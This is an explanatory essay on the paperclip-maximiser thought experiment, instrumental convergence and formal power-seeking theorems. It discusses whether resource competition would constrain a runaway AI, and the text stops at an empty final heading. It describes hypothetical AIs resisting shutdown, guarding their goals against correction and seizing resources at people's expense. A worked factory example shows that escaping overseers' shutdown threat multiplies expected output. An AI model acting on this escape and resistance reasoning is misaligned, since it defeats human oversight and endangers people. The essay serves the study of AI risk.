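# The paperclip maximiser and whether competition for resources would constrain a runaway AI

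## What is the paperclip maximiser, and what was it meant to show?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI is far more capable than any human, and it turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. People die in the process, although the AI is not hostile to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the thought experiment in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Writers on AI risk have used it ever since to illustrate how a powerful AI with a harmless-sounding goal could destroy humanity.

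Paperclips are a placeholder for any goal, as Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) explained after an interview with Bostrom. Hardly anyone in the debate expects a real AI to want paperclips, but people do dispute how far such an AI could get. Energy and metal are scarce, and most valuable resources already have owners who would fight to keep them. Perhaps competition for resources would stop the AI long before it reached space.

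### The terms

Saying that an AI "wants" paperclips means that it picks its actions by how many paperclips they will lead to, and implies nothing about feelings. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only because it helps to achieve the final goal. For the AI in the story, paperclips are the final goal, while steel and the money to buy it are instrumental goals. A *maximiser* always prefers an outcome with more of what it values, so it would rather have a billion and one paperclips than a billion. A *satisficer* accepts any outcome above a set threshold, so it could stop at a million.

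Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community doesn't either, because although it can do what no single scientist can, it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect (Bostrom points out that nobody can have a conversation with it).

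A *runaway AI* is an AI outside human control that keeps expanding its use of resources (energy, matter, computing hardware, land and money). It need not be a superintelligence. The thought experiment has a wiki entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. The entry includes a version without any leap in intelligence, in which society has already handed most of its work to machines and an AI of barely general ability takes over the rest with some fairly narrow trick.

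### Two passages in one paper

Bostrom's paper mentions paperclips twice, for different purposes. The first mention is in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from ordinary technology. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence might want only to serve humanity and feel no urge to rebel. It could also have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist every attempt to change it. Bostrom is arguing here against the habit of picturing artificial minds as human ones, and he describes no catastrophe. He made the same complaint a decade later in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a 2014 article on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre, where he objects that people imagine a superintelligence as a very clever maths nerd. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws the same lesson from the paperclip example, saying that an AI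 might pursue its goals so strangely that even a human psychopath would be a poor comparison.

Bostrom later named the general claim behind this passage the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In 2003 he said only that the paperclip case "seems perfectly possible", which is more an appeal to intuition than an argument. Some critics deny that a very intelligent agent would keep such a goal. The weaker claim that AIs are not "automatically nice" is widely accepted. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), for example, readily agrees with it in his reply to a challenge from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

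The famous passage comes later in the paper, where Bostrom discusses whether to hurry or delay the development of superintelligence. He considers how its makers might fail to give it a philanthropic goal. A well-meaning team of programmers could make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the result might be an AI whose top goal is manufacturing paperclips, and which transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into places for making them. He then describes a less extreme failure, in which the world looks desirable to the AI's makers but has lost something essential to human flourishing.

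On Bostrom's account, a very intelligent AI could notice the mistake in its goal and still have no reason to correct it. An agent rates its options by the goals it has now, and an AI that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if it changes itself to want something else. Bostrom offers this argument as good news, since it implies that an AI that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly, but it applies equally to an AI that starts out wanting paperclips.

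Other assumptions in the paper matter more for the question of competition. Bostrom thinks that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence may take days rather than years. He expects the first superintelligence to quickly develop molecular manufacturing, self-reproducing interstellar probes and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. It would quite possibly have no rival, and it could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. Each of these assumptions removes an obstacle before the AI starts making paperclips. The paper therefore describes a case in which neither scarcity nor opposition checks the AI, and doesn't answer someone who thinks they would. Bostrom supports the description only briefly, in what he calls a "cartoonish sketch".

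### The factory and the Riemann hypothesis

Many people know a version set in a factory, which comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A review on the website Fourmilab retells and expands it. A paperclip factory installs a high-end computer system to design its products, automate manufacturing, and manage buying and distribution. The system has an internet connection, and at some point it becomes superintelligent. The factory installed it to gain an advantage over competitors, so in this telling competition between firms helps bring about the dangerous AI.

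The factory version also differs from the 2003 version, where the goal is wrong from the day the programmers design it. For the factory's AI, "make more paperclips" is a good instruction while the system is weak, and the owner is happy as it improves. Trouble comes only when the AI is smart enough to see that it could make even more paperclips by taking control away from people. Later writers tend to combine the two versions. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 chapter about Bostrom, describes an AI tasked with improving a factory's output, then finishes the story by quoting the 2003 paper, which has no such factory.

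In a similar but older story, an AI is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. People commonly credit this example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, but the attribution is uncertain. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* qualifies it with "possibly". Minsky published a more general warning in his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (1984). According to a University of Houston summary, he argued that people rarely know exactly what they want and are bad at putting it into words, and that the "ultimate risk" lies in programs that make themselves ever more powerful.

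Bostrom himself had published a story much like the Riemann one a year before the paperclip example. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagines that people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He explains that the makers have mistakenly promoted a subgoal to a "supergoal", so something they valued as a means has become the AI's final goal.

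The mathematical stories differ from the paperclip story in how the AI uses resources. An AI looking for a proof needs matter only for its computers, and its task ends, at least in theory, when it finds the proof. An AI making paperclips can always make more, and it needs matter for both the factories and the paperclips themselves.

### Who thought of it first?

Bostrom credits nobody for the paperclip example in his paper, though he cites Yudkowsky on two other points. Yudkowsky had already used the example on 11 March 2003, when he wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of radical technology, about "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". LessWrong users quote the passage in their discussion of the wiki entry. The date is consistent with the list's numbered archive, where Yudkowsky's message is no. 4140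 and an earlier message, no. 4124 (Finney, 2003), is dated 10 March.

Bostrom's paper appeared some months later, that summer, but this does not settle who came up with the idea. Authors usually submit conference papers well in advance, so the two may have been writing at about the same time, and Bostrom plainly knew Yudkowsky's work. Yudkowsky's sentence also mentions paperclips without explanation. He may have made up the example on the spot or expected his readers to know it already.

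Yudkowsky believes that he wrote an even earlier message, and in 2023 he reportedly offered $200 to anyone who could find it. No such message has surfaced. A forum user who had an AI model search the archives also found nothing before March 2003. That search is weak evidence, because it dated the first paperclip discussion on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded, to June 2004, when Yudkowsky (2004) was already debating paperclips there on 15 February, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*. Editors of the wiki entry have also disagreed about whom to credit. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), which preserves an older wording, says Bostrom was the first to describe the idea. The edit log on the Alignment Forum shows that an editor replaced a mention of "conversations" between the two men with a mention of Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. Conversations would explain why both men used the example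 in the same year, but that is a guess.

The February 2004 exchange also shows how easily people misread the example. Keith Henson, another member of the list, suggested that the AI might start to think about what paperclips are for. It could then switch to plastic, or to report covers, which hold paper together better, and end up making magnetic media. This treats paperclips as an instrumental goal, a way to keep papers together, but in the thought experiment they are the final goal. The AI wants them for their own sake and has no reason to care whether anyone has papers to clip.

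### A wrong goal or a goal nobody chose

The two men now draw different lessons from the story. In Bostrom's version, humans specify the wrong goal and the AI pursues it faithfully, which researchers call a failure of *outer alignment*. His 2014 book uses a related term, "perverse instantiation", which the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains as an AI achieving a seemingly benign final goal in a way that its makers find perverse. The emphasis on specification fits the kind of AI Bostrom had in mind in 2003, when he recommended building superintelligence with an explicit, clearly identified top goal. The obvious place for a mistake in such a design is the goal that the designers write down.

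Yudkowsky says he meant something else. In his version, humans try to give the AI a sensible goal, but the process that produces the AI leaves it with a different one that looks random from the outside. This is a failure of *inner alignment*. The paperclips are microscopic molecular shapes, not office supplies, and they happen to satisfy the AI's odd goal better per gram than anything else. Yudkowsky later used the term "squiggles" to make this clearer, and the wiki entry now uses that name.

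It is hard to confirm that this was the original lesson. In the March 2003 message, the sentence after the mention of paperclips makes a different point, that the goal seems "stupid" to people only because they judge it with their whole moral outlook. That is closer to Bostrom's first passage, on motives that are not humanlike, than to either kind of failure. Several LessWrong users object to the renaming because they consider paperclips and squiggles separate ideas. One asks where anybody has argued that an AI would end up making molecular squiggles rather than paperclips or anything else.

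The two readings have mostly the same implications for resources, because in both the AI's goal is to have ever more of something it must build out of matter. They differ in what people could do beforehand. Designers who write down a goal can at least try to include a cap, but if training produces a goal nobody chose, people may not know how much the AI wants until it starts collecting resources.

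### What competition could limit

Yudkowsky's short version of the danger, which Caplan reprints, is that a paperclip maximiser doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips, so leaving you alive would mean fewer paperclips. In this story, people die because the AI competes with them for resources. The argument rests on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, including acquiring resources. The objection is that the same competition ought to hold the AI back.

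The claim that competition would constrain a runaway AI can mean three things. One is that resources are scarce, so the AI runs short of electricity or copper whether or not anyone opposes it. Another is that rivals, such as companies, governments or other AI systems, hold the resources. The third is that taking resources means a fight, which destroys equipment, uses energy and might end in defeat. The last two depend on *power*, the ability to take resources or keep them against opposition. Scarcity doesn't depend on power, because even an AI that had beaten every opponent would have a limited supply of sunlight.

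Constraints also differ in what they limit, and the difference matters. A limit on speed slows the AI's growth. If it has to wait ten years for new power stations, people have ten more years to notice and react, but the AI may end up just as large. A limit on extent caps how much it finally gets. For example, an equally strong rival might hold on to half of the solar system. A limit on harm reduces what humans lose.

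Whether people survive doesn't depend only on how far an AI spreads. An AI might spread through most of the solar system, with little to limit it, and still leave the Earth to people. It might also kill everyone without ever spreading beyond the Earth's surface, which would be far short of the ending in Bostrom's story.

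## Why would an AI that wants paperclips want energy, materials and power?

A paperclip maximiser needs steel to make paperclips. The usual explanation for why it would also want power stations, computers and other people's land, and would fight to keep them, is that they would help with nearly any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Two papers, one by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and one by Bostrom, set out the argument with very little mathematics.

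### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that giving an AI a harmless goal does not make it harmless. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs of any design to have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation he gave the year before, uses the example of a robot that plays chess. He predicts that unless people design it very carefully, the robot will resist attempts to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. This doesn't require malice. The robot can't play chess if someone unplugs it, so letting that happen would be a terrible choice by its own standards.

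Omohundro's argument starts with an intelligent system, which he defines as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however its engineers built it. Once it is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware, and it has a strong reason to improve them because a better algorithm improves everything it does afterwards. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would be a disaster by its present standards, so it will study itself closely and make its goal explicit before it changes anything. Omohundro thinks it will end up with a *utility function*, a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is. For the paperclip AI, the score could be the number of paperclips.

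He supports this with the expected utility theorem from economics. Roughly, an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it were maximising the probability-weighted average of some utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy travelling in circles. Competition in markets and evolution pushes agents to fix only the inconsistencies that rivals currently exploit. A self-improving AI would look for all of its inconsistencies and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. It would then judge everything, including its own survival, by the effect on its goal. Such an agent wants space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), because more of them helps with almost any goal. It has no built-in concern for anyone hurt when it acquires them.

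### Bostrom's five categories

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) credits Omohundro with pioneering work but finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an urge that the AI feels. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns. Most people file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

Bostrom gives the idea its present name and states it more carefully. He calls some instrumental values convergent, meaning that an agent that attains them has a better chance of achieving its final goal, and that this is true of many different goals in many different circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values, but he allows for exceptions and lists a good number of them.

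He discusses five categories, beginning with self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so an AI could take precautions against shutdown without valuing its own life. Survival may still matter less to software than to people, because a program with exact copies loses little when one is destroyed.

The next category is keeping one's goals, or "goal-content integrity", which Bostrom had already argued for in 2003. However, an AI that wants to make deals with people might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal, and let them verify this, because they won't make deals with an AI they can't trust.

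Better thinking, which Bostrom calls "cognitive enhancement", helps an agent make better decisions, but it uses resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom disagrees with Omohundro about how far an AI would go to remove inconsistencies from its reasoning. He argues that an agent loses little by keeping them if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them.

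With better technology, an agent can get more of what it values from the same inputs. Bostrom expects a superintelligence without serious rivals to develop self-replicating spacecraft, among other technologies. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that efficiency improvements are worth more the sooner they are made, because each one uses resources once and then benefits the system for the rest of its life.

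Bostrom thinks it is entirely unwarranted to assume that an AI would stop at a modest amount of resources because it lacks the social motives, such as status, mates and influence, for which people often accumulate wealth. Extra matter and energy could run the AI's mind faster and for longer, or provide backups and defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Expansion also requires fewer resources as technology improves, since a single successful self-copying probe could start the settlement of a large part of the universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to plan better for it and to guard it.

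Bostrom made clear in 2012 that this picture of unlimited expansion is about an AI without rivals, and he conceded that competition could weaken an AI's reasons to acquire resources. Agents without efficient technology may find that expansion isn't worth the investment. A latecomer may find that others of similar power have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom also admits that we don't fully understand the strategic questions facing an AI that isn't sure whether it has powerful rivals, and that these may qualify the thesis in important ways.

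### The premises

To conclude that an AI will take resources at people's expense, one needs four premises:

1. More resources allow the AI to achieve more of its final goal.
2. The expected gain exceeds the cost and risk of getting them.
3. The AI sees this and can act on it.
4. Nothing in its goal protects humans or what they own.

It takes some effort to think of a goal for which extra resources are useless. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible. That AI would have no reason to expand even if nobody stood in its way. (Goals that an AI can fully satisfy are less clear-cut, because extra resources may still make it surer of success.)

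Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's definition refers to the chances that the agent realises its goal, which suits a goal like proving a theorem but fits a paperclip maximiser badly, because no number of paperclips would complete the job. The natural measure for a maximiser is the expected number of paperclips, which is the sum of each possible total multiplied by its probability.

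If resources would help the AI but are too difficult or too dangerous to take, it leaves them alone for now. Much of the debate about competition is about this premise, because owners who defend their property make it harder and riskier to take. The property is protected only as long as that remains true. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with people while that serves its goal, but turns on them once it expects to get more digits by destroying humanity.

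An AI may also fail to see the opportunity, or lack the means to use it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post, takes Omohundro to be describing existing kinds of AI. The word "fantasies" seems fair for an ordinary chess program, which searches through legal moves and doesn't consider stealing electricity. Omohundro's robot, however, can model the world beyond the board and act in it. A lack of ability protects people only until someone builds a more able system, so it limits how soon an AI expands but is little guide to how far it would eventually get.

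An AI whose goal protects people may still want just as much energy and matter. It would have to expand around them, so the protection mainly limits harm. Without it, the AI has no reason to treat ore in someone's warehouse differently from ore in the ground, except that the warehouse is guarded. Power therefore becomes an instrumental goal too. When others hold the resources, Omohundro expects AIs to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Nothing in the premises implies that a paperclip AI prefers violence to trade. It would use whichever method yields the most paperclips overall. Bostrom notes that people could also be in danger as possible threats to the AI, and not only for their atoms.

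### A factory with ten periods

How much an AI gains by acquiring resources before making paperclips depends on what it gives up and what it risks. Suppose an AI has ten periods to run a factory that can make 100 paperclips per period. In each period it either produces at full capacity or makes nothing and doubles its capacity. Producing in every period gives 1,000 clips. Investing for the first eight or nine periods and producing in the rest gives 51,200. So even though the AI wants only paperclips, its best plan here is to make none for at least the first eight periods.

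The result depends heavily on how many periods the AI has. With two periods, investing first gains nothing, because making 200 clips in the second period gives the same total as making 100 in each. With three periods, investing first lets the AI make 400 clips instead of 300, and with twenty it can make more than 52 million instead of 2,000.

Now suppose that expansion alarms people, and that each period of investment carries a chance *q* that they shut the factory down for good. If the AI invests for *k* periods and then produces, the expected number of clips is

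100 × 2ᵏ × (1 − q)ᵏ × (10 − k)

Nine periods of investment beat pure production only while *q* is below about 35%, and a single period only while *q* is below 4/9, or about 44%. The AI can also choose something in between, and its best plan changes with the risk:

| Chance of shutdown per period of investment | Best number of periods to invest | Chance of surviving them | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
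| 0% | 8 or 9 | 100% | 51,200 |
| 10% | 8 | 43% | 22,040 |
| 20% | 8 | 17% | 8,590 |
| 30% | 7 | 8% | 3,162 |
| 40% | 4 or 5 | 13% or 8% | 1,244 |
| 45% | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |

If each period of investment carries a 30% risk of losing everything, an AI that maximises expected clips will turn down a guaranteed 1,000 clips for a plan that fails 92% of the time. A more cautious agent would keep producing, which the expected utility theorem allows, since an agent's utility function can give the thousandth clip much less weight than the first. More time makes greater risks worthwhile, but if the risk per period, *q*, is one half or more, investment doesn't increase the expected number of clips over any number of periods, because the danger of losing everything cancels out the doubling.

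A threat to shut the factory down discourages expansion more if people carry it out only against an AI that expands. If the probability of shutdown is the same in every period whether or not the AI expands, investing for a single period is worthwhile at any probability up to just under one half.

Now suppose *q* is 30%, but the AI can spend one period removing the threat, perhaps by copying itself to a place its owners can't reach. The attempt carries the same 30% risk, but if it works, all later investment is safe. The nine remaining periods are then worth up to 25,600 clips, so the attempt is worth 17,920 on average, more than five times the best the AI could do otherwise. Even if the AI expected a 96% chance of failure, the attempt would be worth more than quiet production. The threat makes expansion less attractive but escape very attractive, so the AI's behaviour depends on whether escape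 is possible.

The example favours the AI in one respect, because it assumes the factory can grow to 512 times its original size without running short of steel or electricity.

### What if getting resources is expensive?

A recent objection concerns the step from "resources are useful" to "the AI will go and get them". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines ways AI could cause a catastrophe and what might prevent each one. It begins with a version of the claim that is certainly true. If an agent gains new plans while its old ones remain available at no extra cost and keep their value, the best expected result it can attain cannot go down, because it can ignore the new plans. In the factory example, the option to invest is worthless at a risk of 45%, but it does no harm because the AI can decline it and still make its 1,000 clips.

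Acquiring a resource differs from receiving a free option because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, acquisition may take time, change the environment and provoke responses that reduce its value. If the paperclip factory buys up all the steel in the region, its competitors may complain and its owners may send inspectors. The AI can then no longer carry on undisturbed, and it may be worse off than if it had bought nothing. The result about free options also allows the new options to add nothing, and it doesn't show whether a trained system would use them well. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that resources have instrumental value for some objectives in some environments, but that capability alone doesn't establish a universal tendency to accumulate them. They make the same point about formal theorems on power-seeking, which also rest on particular assumptions.

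A defender of Bostrom can accept nearly all of this. Bostrom weighs benefits against drawbacks throughout his paper, and he expects unlimited expansion only where mature technology has made resources easy to obtain and no rival stands in the way. The objection does refute the slogan that more resources are always better for an agent. It also means that nobody can predict from the thesis alone that a particular AI will seize the power grid. Anyone who predicts this also has to show that the grid is worth more to that AI, in its circumstances, than the trouble of taking it.

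### Must a rational AI keep its goal?

In the factory, the AI may make no paperclips until the ninth period. The plan makes sense only if the AI still wants paperclips by then, which Bostrom's second category is supposed to ensure. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that this part of the thesis is false. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality. On their view, an agent that abandons a goal never violates means-rationality, because it no longer has the goal by the time it fails to achieve it.

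One example from Southan, Ward and Semler, in a version that a critic simplified for LessWrong, is about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She paints on the first day without pressing the button, then stops on the second because she no longer cares about the wall. In their view, she has never been instrumentally irrational.

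The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button. At that moment she still wanted a blue wall, and she knew that she wouldn't get one unless she kept wanting it. People are irrational about means when they don't take a necessary step towards their goal, and here keeping the goal was a necessary step. The paper calls this the "delay objection" and answers that agents normally mustn't deprive themselves of the means they will need, but that this rule doesn't apply when the means is the goal itself.

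The critic seems to be right about maximisers, at least, since they rate their options by the goal they have now. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion contrasts them with an agent that scores each future moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment. That agent would want to switch at once to a goal that is very easy to achieve. Southan answers that the paper doesn't depend on any particular utility function or predict what an AI will do. It claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent from dropping its goal. He agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals.

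Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, most of the case for acquiring resources still holds. An AI that might lose its goal has less reason to make long investments, much like one that might be shut down, but the effect can be small. If the factory AI had a 10% chance in each period of losing interest in paperclips, it would still make the most paperclips on average by investing for eight periods. An AI that did switch from paperclips to cakes would still need electricity, and it would start with everything it had gathered to make paperclips.

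The timing problem is a stronger objection to the prediction that an AI will resist attempts to correct its goal. If an AI can drop a goal without being irrational, its designers may have a better chance of building one that lets them change its goal. They would still have to design it to accept the change, because it could also keep its original goal without being irrational.

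## Has it been proved that most goals favour gathering resources?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that most goals favour gathering resources. Several researchers have since tried to prove it mathematically, but have succeeded only for simplified models. In one model, an AI strips a region of its resources whenever it gains more elsewhere by doing so than it loses. In others, most possible goals favour keeping options open, but it is still a conjecture that this means gathering resources. Nobody has proved that a real AI would gather resources, and critics dispute how relevant the theorems are to real AIs.

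### A universe made of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine a universe that consists of separate regions. The agent has a pool of resources, and time passes in steps. At each step:

1. The agent divides some or all of its resources among the regions.
2. What it puts into a region determines which actions it can take there. It can always do nothing.
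3. Each action changes the state of its region, and may use up resources or produce new ones.
4. Whatever the agent has left or has gained returns to the pool, and it can use this anywhere at the next step.

The agent scores each region by its state when the agent stops, then adds up the scores. It knows in advance how every region will respond, and it picks the plan with the highest total. "Resources" is meant very broadly here. It includes whatever the agent needs to travel to a distant region, as well as technology, because owning a machine makes new actions possible.

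Suppose the agent doesn't care about one of the regions, so it gives the same score whatever happens there. The region may still be useful if it offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that yields more resources than it uses. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but eventually collect more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the extra resources would raise the highest score the agent can achieve elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. The same is true of an agent that cares a little about the region, if it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

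"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell is a 0, a 1 or an X (burnt). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110, and the agent cares only about another region, which reads 0000. Without touching the people's region, the best it can do is burn two of its own cells and turn the other two into 1s. If it instead burns all four of the people's cells, leaving XXXX, it can turn all four of its own into 1s.

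It wouldn't necessarily help if the agent cared about both regions. If it valued 1s equally everywhere, it would burn three of the six 0s and turn the other three into 1s, so neither 0 in 0110 would survive. The people are safe only if the agent values something close to what they value.

The theorem does allow an agent to leave a region alone. Extracting the resources there may use up more than it yields, or the agent may have no use for them. The agent may also value the region as it is more than what it could gain elsewhere by using those resources. If stripping the region would bring neither a loss nor a gain, an agent that doesn't care about the region could strip it or leave it alone.

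Competition matters to the agent here only because of the resources it would use up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that stripping the Earth would take too many resources to be worthwhile, because every square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly ten times as much chemical energy in plants and other living matter. But those estimates of the available energy don't include the resources needed to take it from people who object, and the theorem can't be used to calculate that amount.

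The model also leaves out an important kind of resistance, because how a region responds depends only on its own state and on what the agent does there. People in one region therefore can't react when the agent strips another or when its pool of resources grows. In the previous section's factory example, the risk of provoking a shutdown could make expansion a bad idea. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model treats rivals crudely, and suggest extending it to agents of similar power that compete for resources. The Bit Universe also has no penalty for delay, so the result is about how far an AI would go and not how fast.

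### What "most" and "power" mean

Benson-Tilsen and Soares work out what follows from a given goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues instead compare all the goals an agent might have. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A reward function, which lists the reward for every state, represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

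Suppose a robot can go left or right. Going left leads to a single room, where it will stay forever. Going right leads to three rooms, and it can choose which of them to stay in forever. Each of the four rooms has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best for three quarters of reward functions.

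The theorems hold even if the rewards aren't random. Take any four different rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 10, and assign them to the rooms in all 24 possible ways. The 10 lands in the left-hand room in 6 of these and on the right in the other 18. In the theorems, "most" means that most rearrangements of any given reward function favour going right, not that most of the AIs people might build would have such goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

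The proof swaps rewards between rooms. If a reward function makes the left-hand room best, swapping that room's reward with the reward of a room on the right produces a reward function that favours going right. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so those favouring left can never be the majority. The argument requires the right-hand side to contain a copy of everything available on the left, which is not true of many environments. This condition is easier to meet for an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run.

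"Power" also has a technical meaning, which is roughly the reward an optimal agent could get from a state onwards, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the robot's power is 50 on the left and 75 on the right, because the best of three draws averages 75. Power in this sense differs from the ability to take resources or keep them against opposition. A student who could enter ten professions has more of it than one who could enter two, without having taken anything from anyone.

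Even in this technical sense, more power isn't always better for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one position leads to three end states and another to only two. The position with three has more power, but passing through it is a detour for two thirds of reward functions.

Being switched off is like the left-hand room, a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could end up in several other places, most rearrangements of any reward function favour staying on. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring system.

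Turner and colleagues reach a much weaker conclusion about resources. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents which care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower other agents, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

### Agents that are not optimal

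No real AI finds the best possible policy in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency to seek power can arise without optimal policies. It covers any procedure that turns settings, such as a reward function, into a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* if rearranging the settings that make it choose one thing can make it choose another. If every setting that sends the robot left has three distinct rearrangements that send it right, then at least three times as many settings send it right as left. The 2019 theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings would send it right as left.

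The wider result covers even agents that aren't pursuing anything. A robot that ignores its reward function and picks a room at random goes right three quarters of the time, so it counts as tending to seek power. The "tendency" therefore reflects how many outcomes lie in each direction. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that goes left whatever its settings, because that robot isn't retargetable.

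Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable, since people want to be able to direct an AI to many different tasks. But a retargetable training process has to respond to changes in the reward function, and Turner doubts that trained AIs simply pursue reward. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), restricts the prediction to systems that do optimise the reward function they were trained on. A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli's paper explains that reward changes an AI's neural network during training, and so affects its later behaviour, but doesn't ensure that the AI will try to get reward in new situations.

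The robot example shows why this is a problem for the theorem. If the robot never entered the right-hand rooms during training, nobody could make it go there by changing the rewards inside them. So people have to examine a training process to find out whether it can be retargeted towards gathering resources.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar offered a partial answer in 2023, according to a summary in Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026). They considered all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training and argued that an agent with one of these goals would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical rather than experimental. It does not assume that the agent wants its training reward, but it still assumes that the agent learns a goal and acts on it.

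### How strong is the bias?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the idea of picking goals at random but questions how much follows from it. He finds that a superintelligence with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more choices later. A bias here means only that the agent is more likely to make a choice than if all its options had equal odds. If seizing the power grid is one of a hundred options, a bias towards it could raise the probability from 1% to 2%.

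The bias against chance can be small. Suppose an agent has three options. One leads to a certain outcome, while each of the others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. The value of a coin toss is the average of two rewards, so it is less likely to be extremely high or low. If all the rewards come from the same bell curve, the certain option is best about 37% of the time, compared with 33% without the bias. The robot's figure of three quarters is far larger because it has only two ways to go and can be sure of reaching whichever room it picks.

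Gallow doesn't find a bias towards survival. Clark quotes him advising against giving better than even odds that the agent will make choices that promote its own survival.

An obvious weakness of Gallow's model is its assumption that how much an agent likes some outcomes reveals nothing about how much it likes others. Real goals are usually more orderly. A paperclip maximiser always prefers worlds with more paperclips, and this regularity is one reason to expect it to want steel. Another objection is that an agent which acts many times could gain control early and use it later, whatever it wants. When a reader raised this, Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident what an agent with random desires would do in such a case. It depends partly on whether the agent decides afresh at each step or commits to a plan at the start, which turns the whole series into one choice.

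*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends what it calls a kernel of truth in the idea of convergence, using a more general framework than the earlier theorems. But it accepts that often none of an agent's options gives it clearly more power than the others, and convergence then doesn't help to predict what it will do. An AI choosing between a copper mine and a computer factory, for example, could do things with each that it couldn't do with the other.

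### From useful to catastrophic

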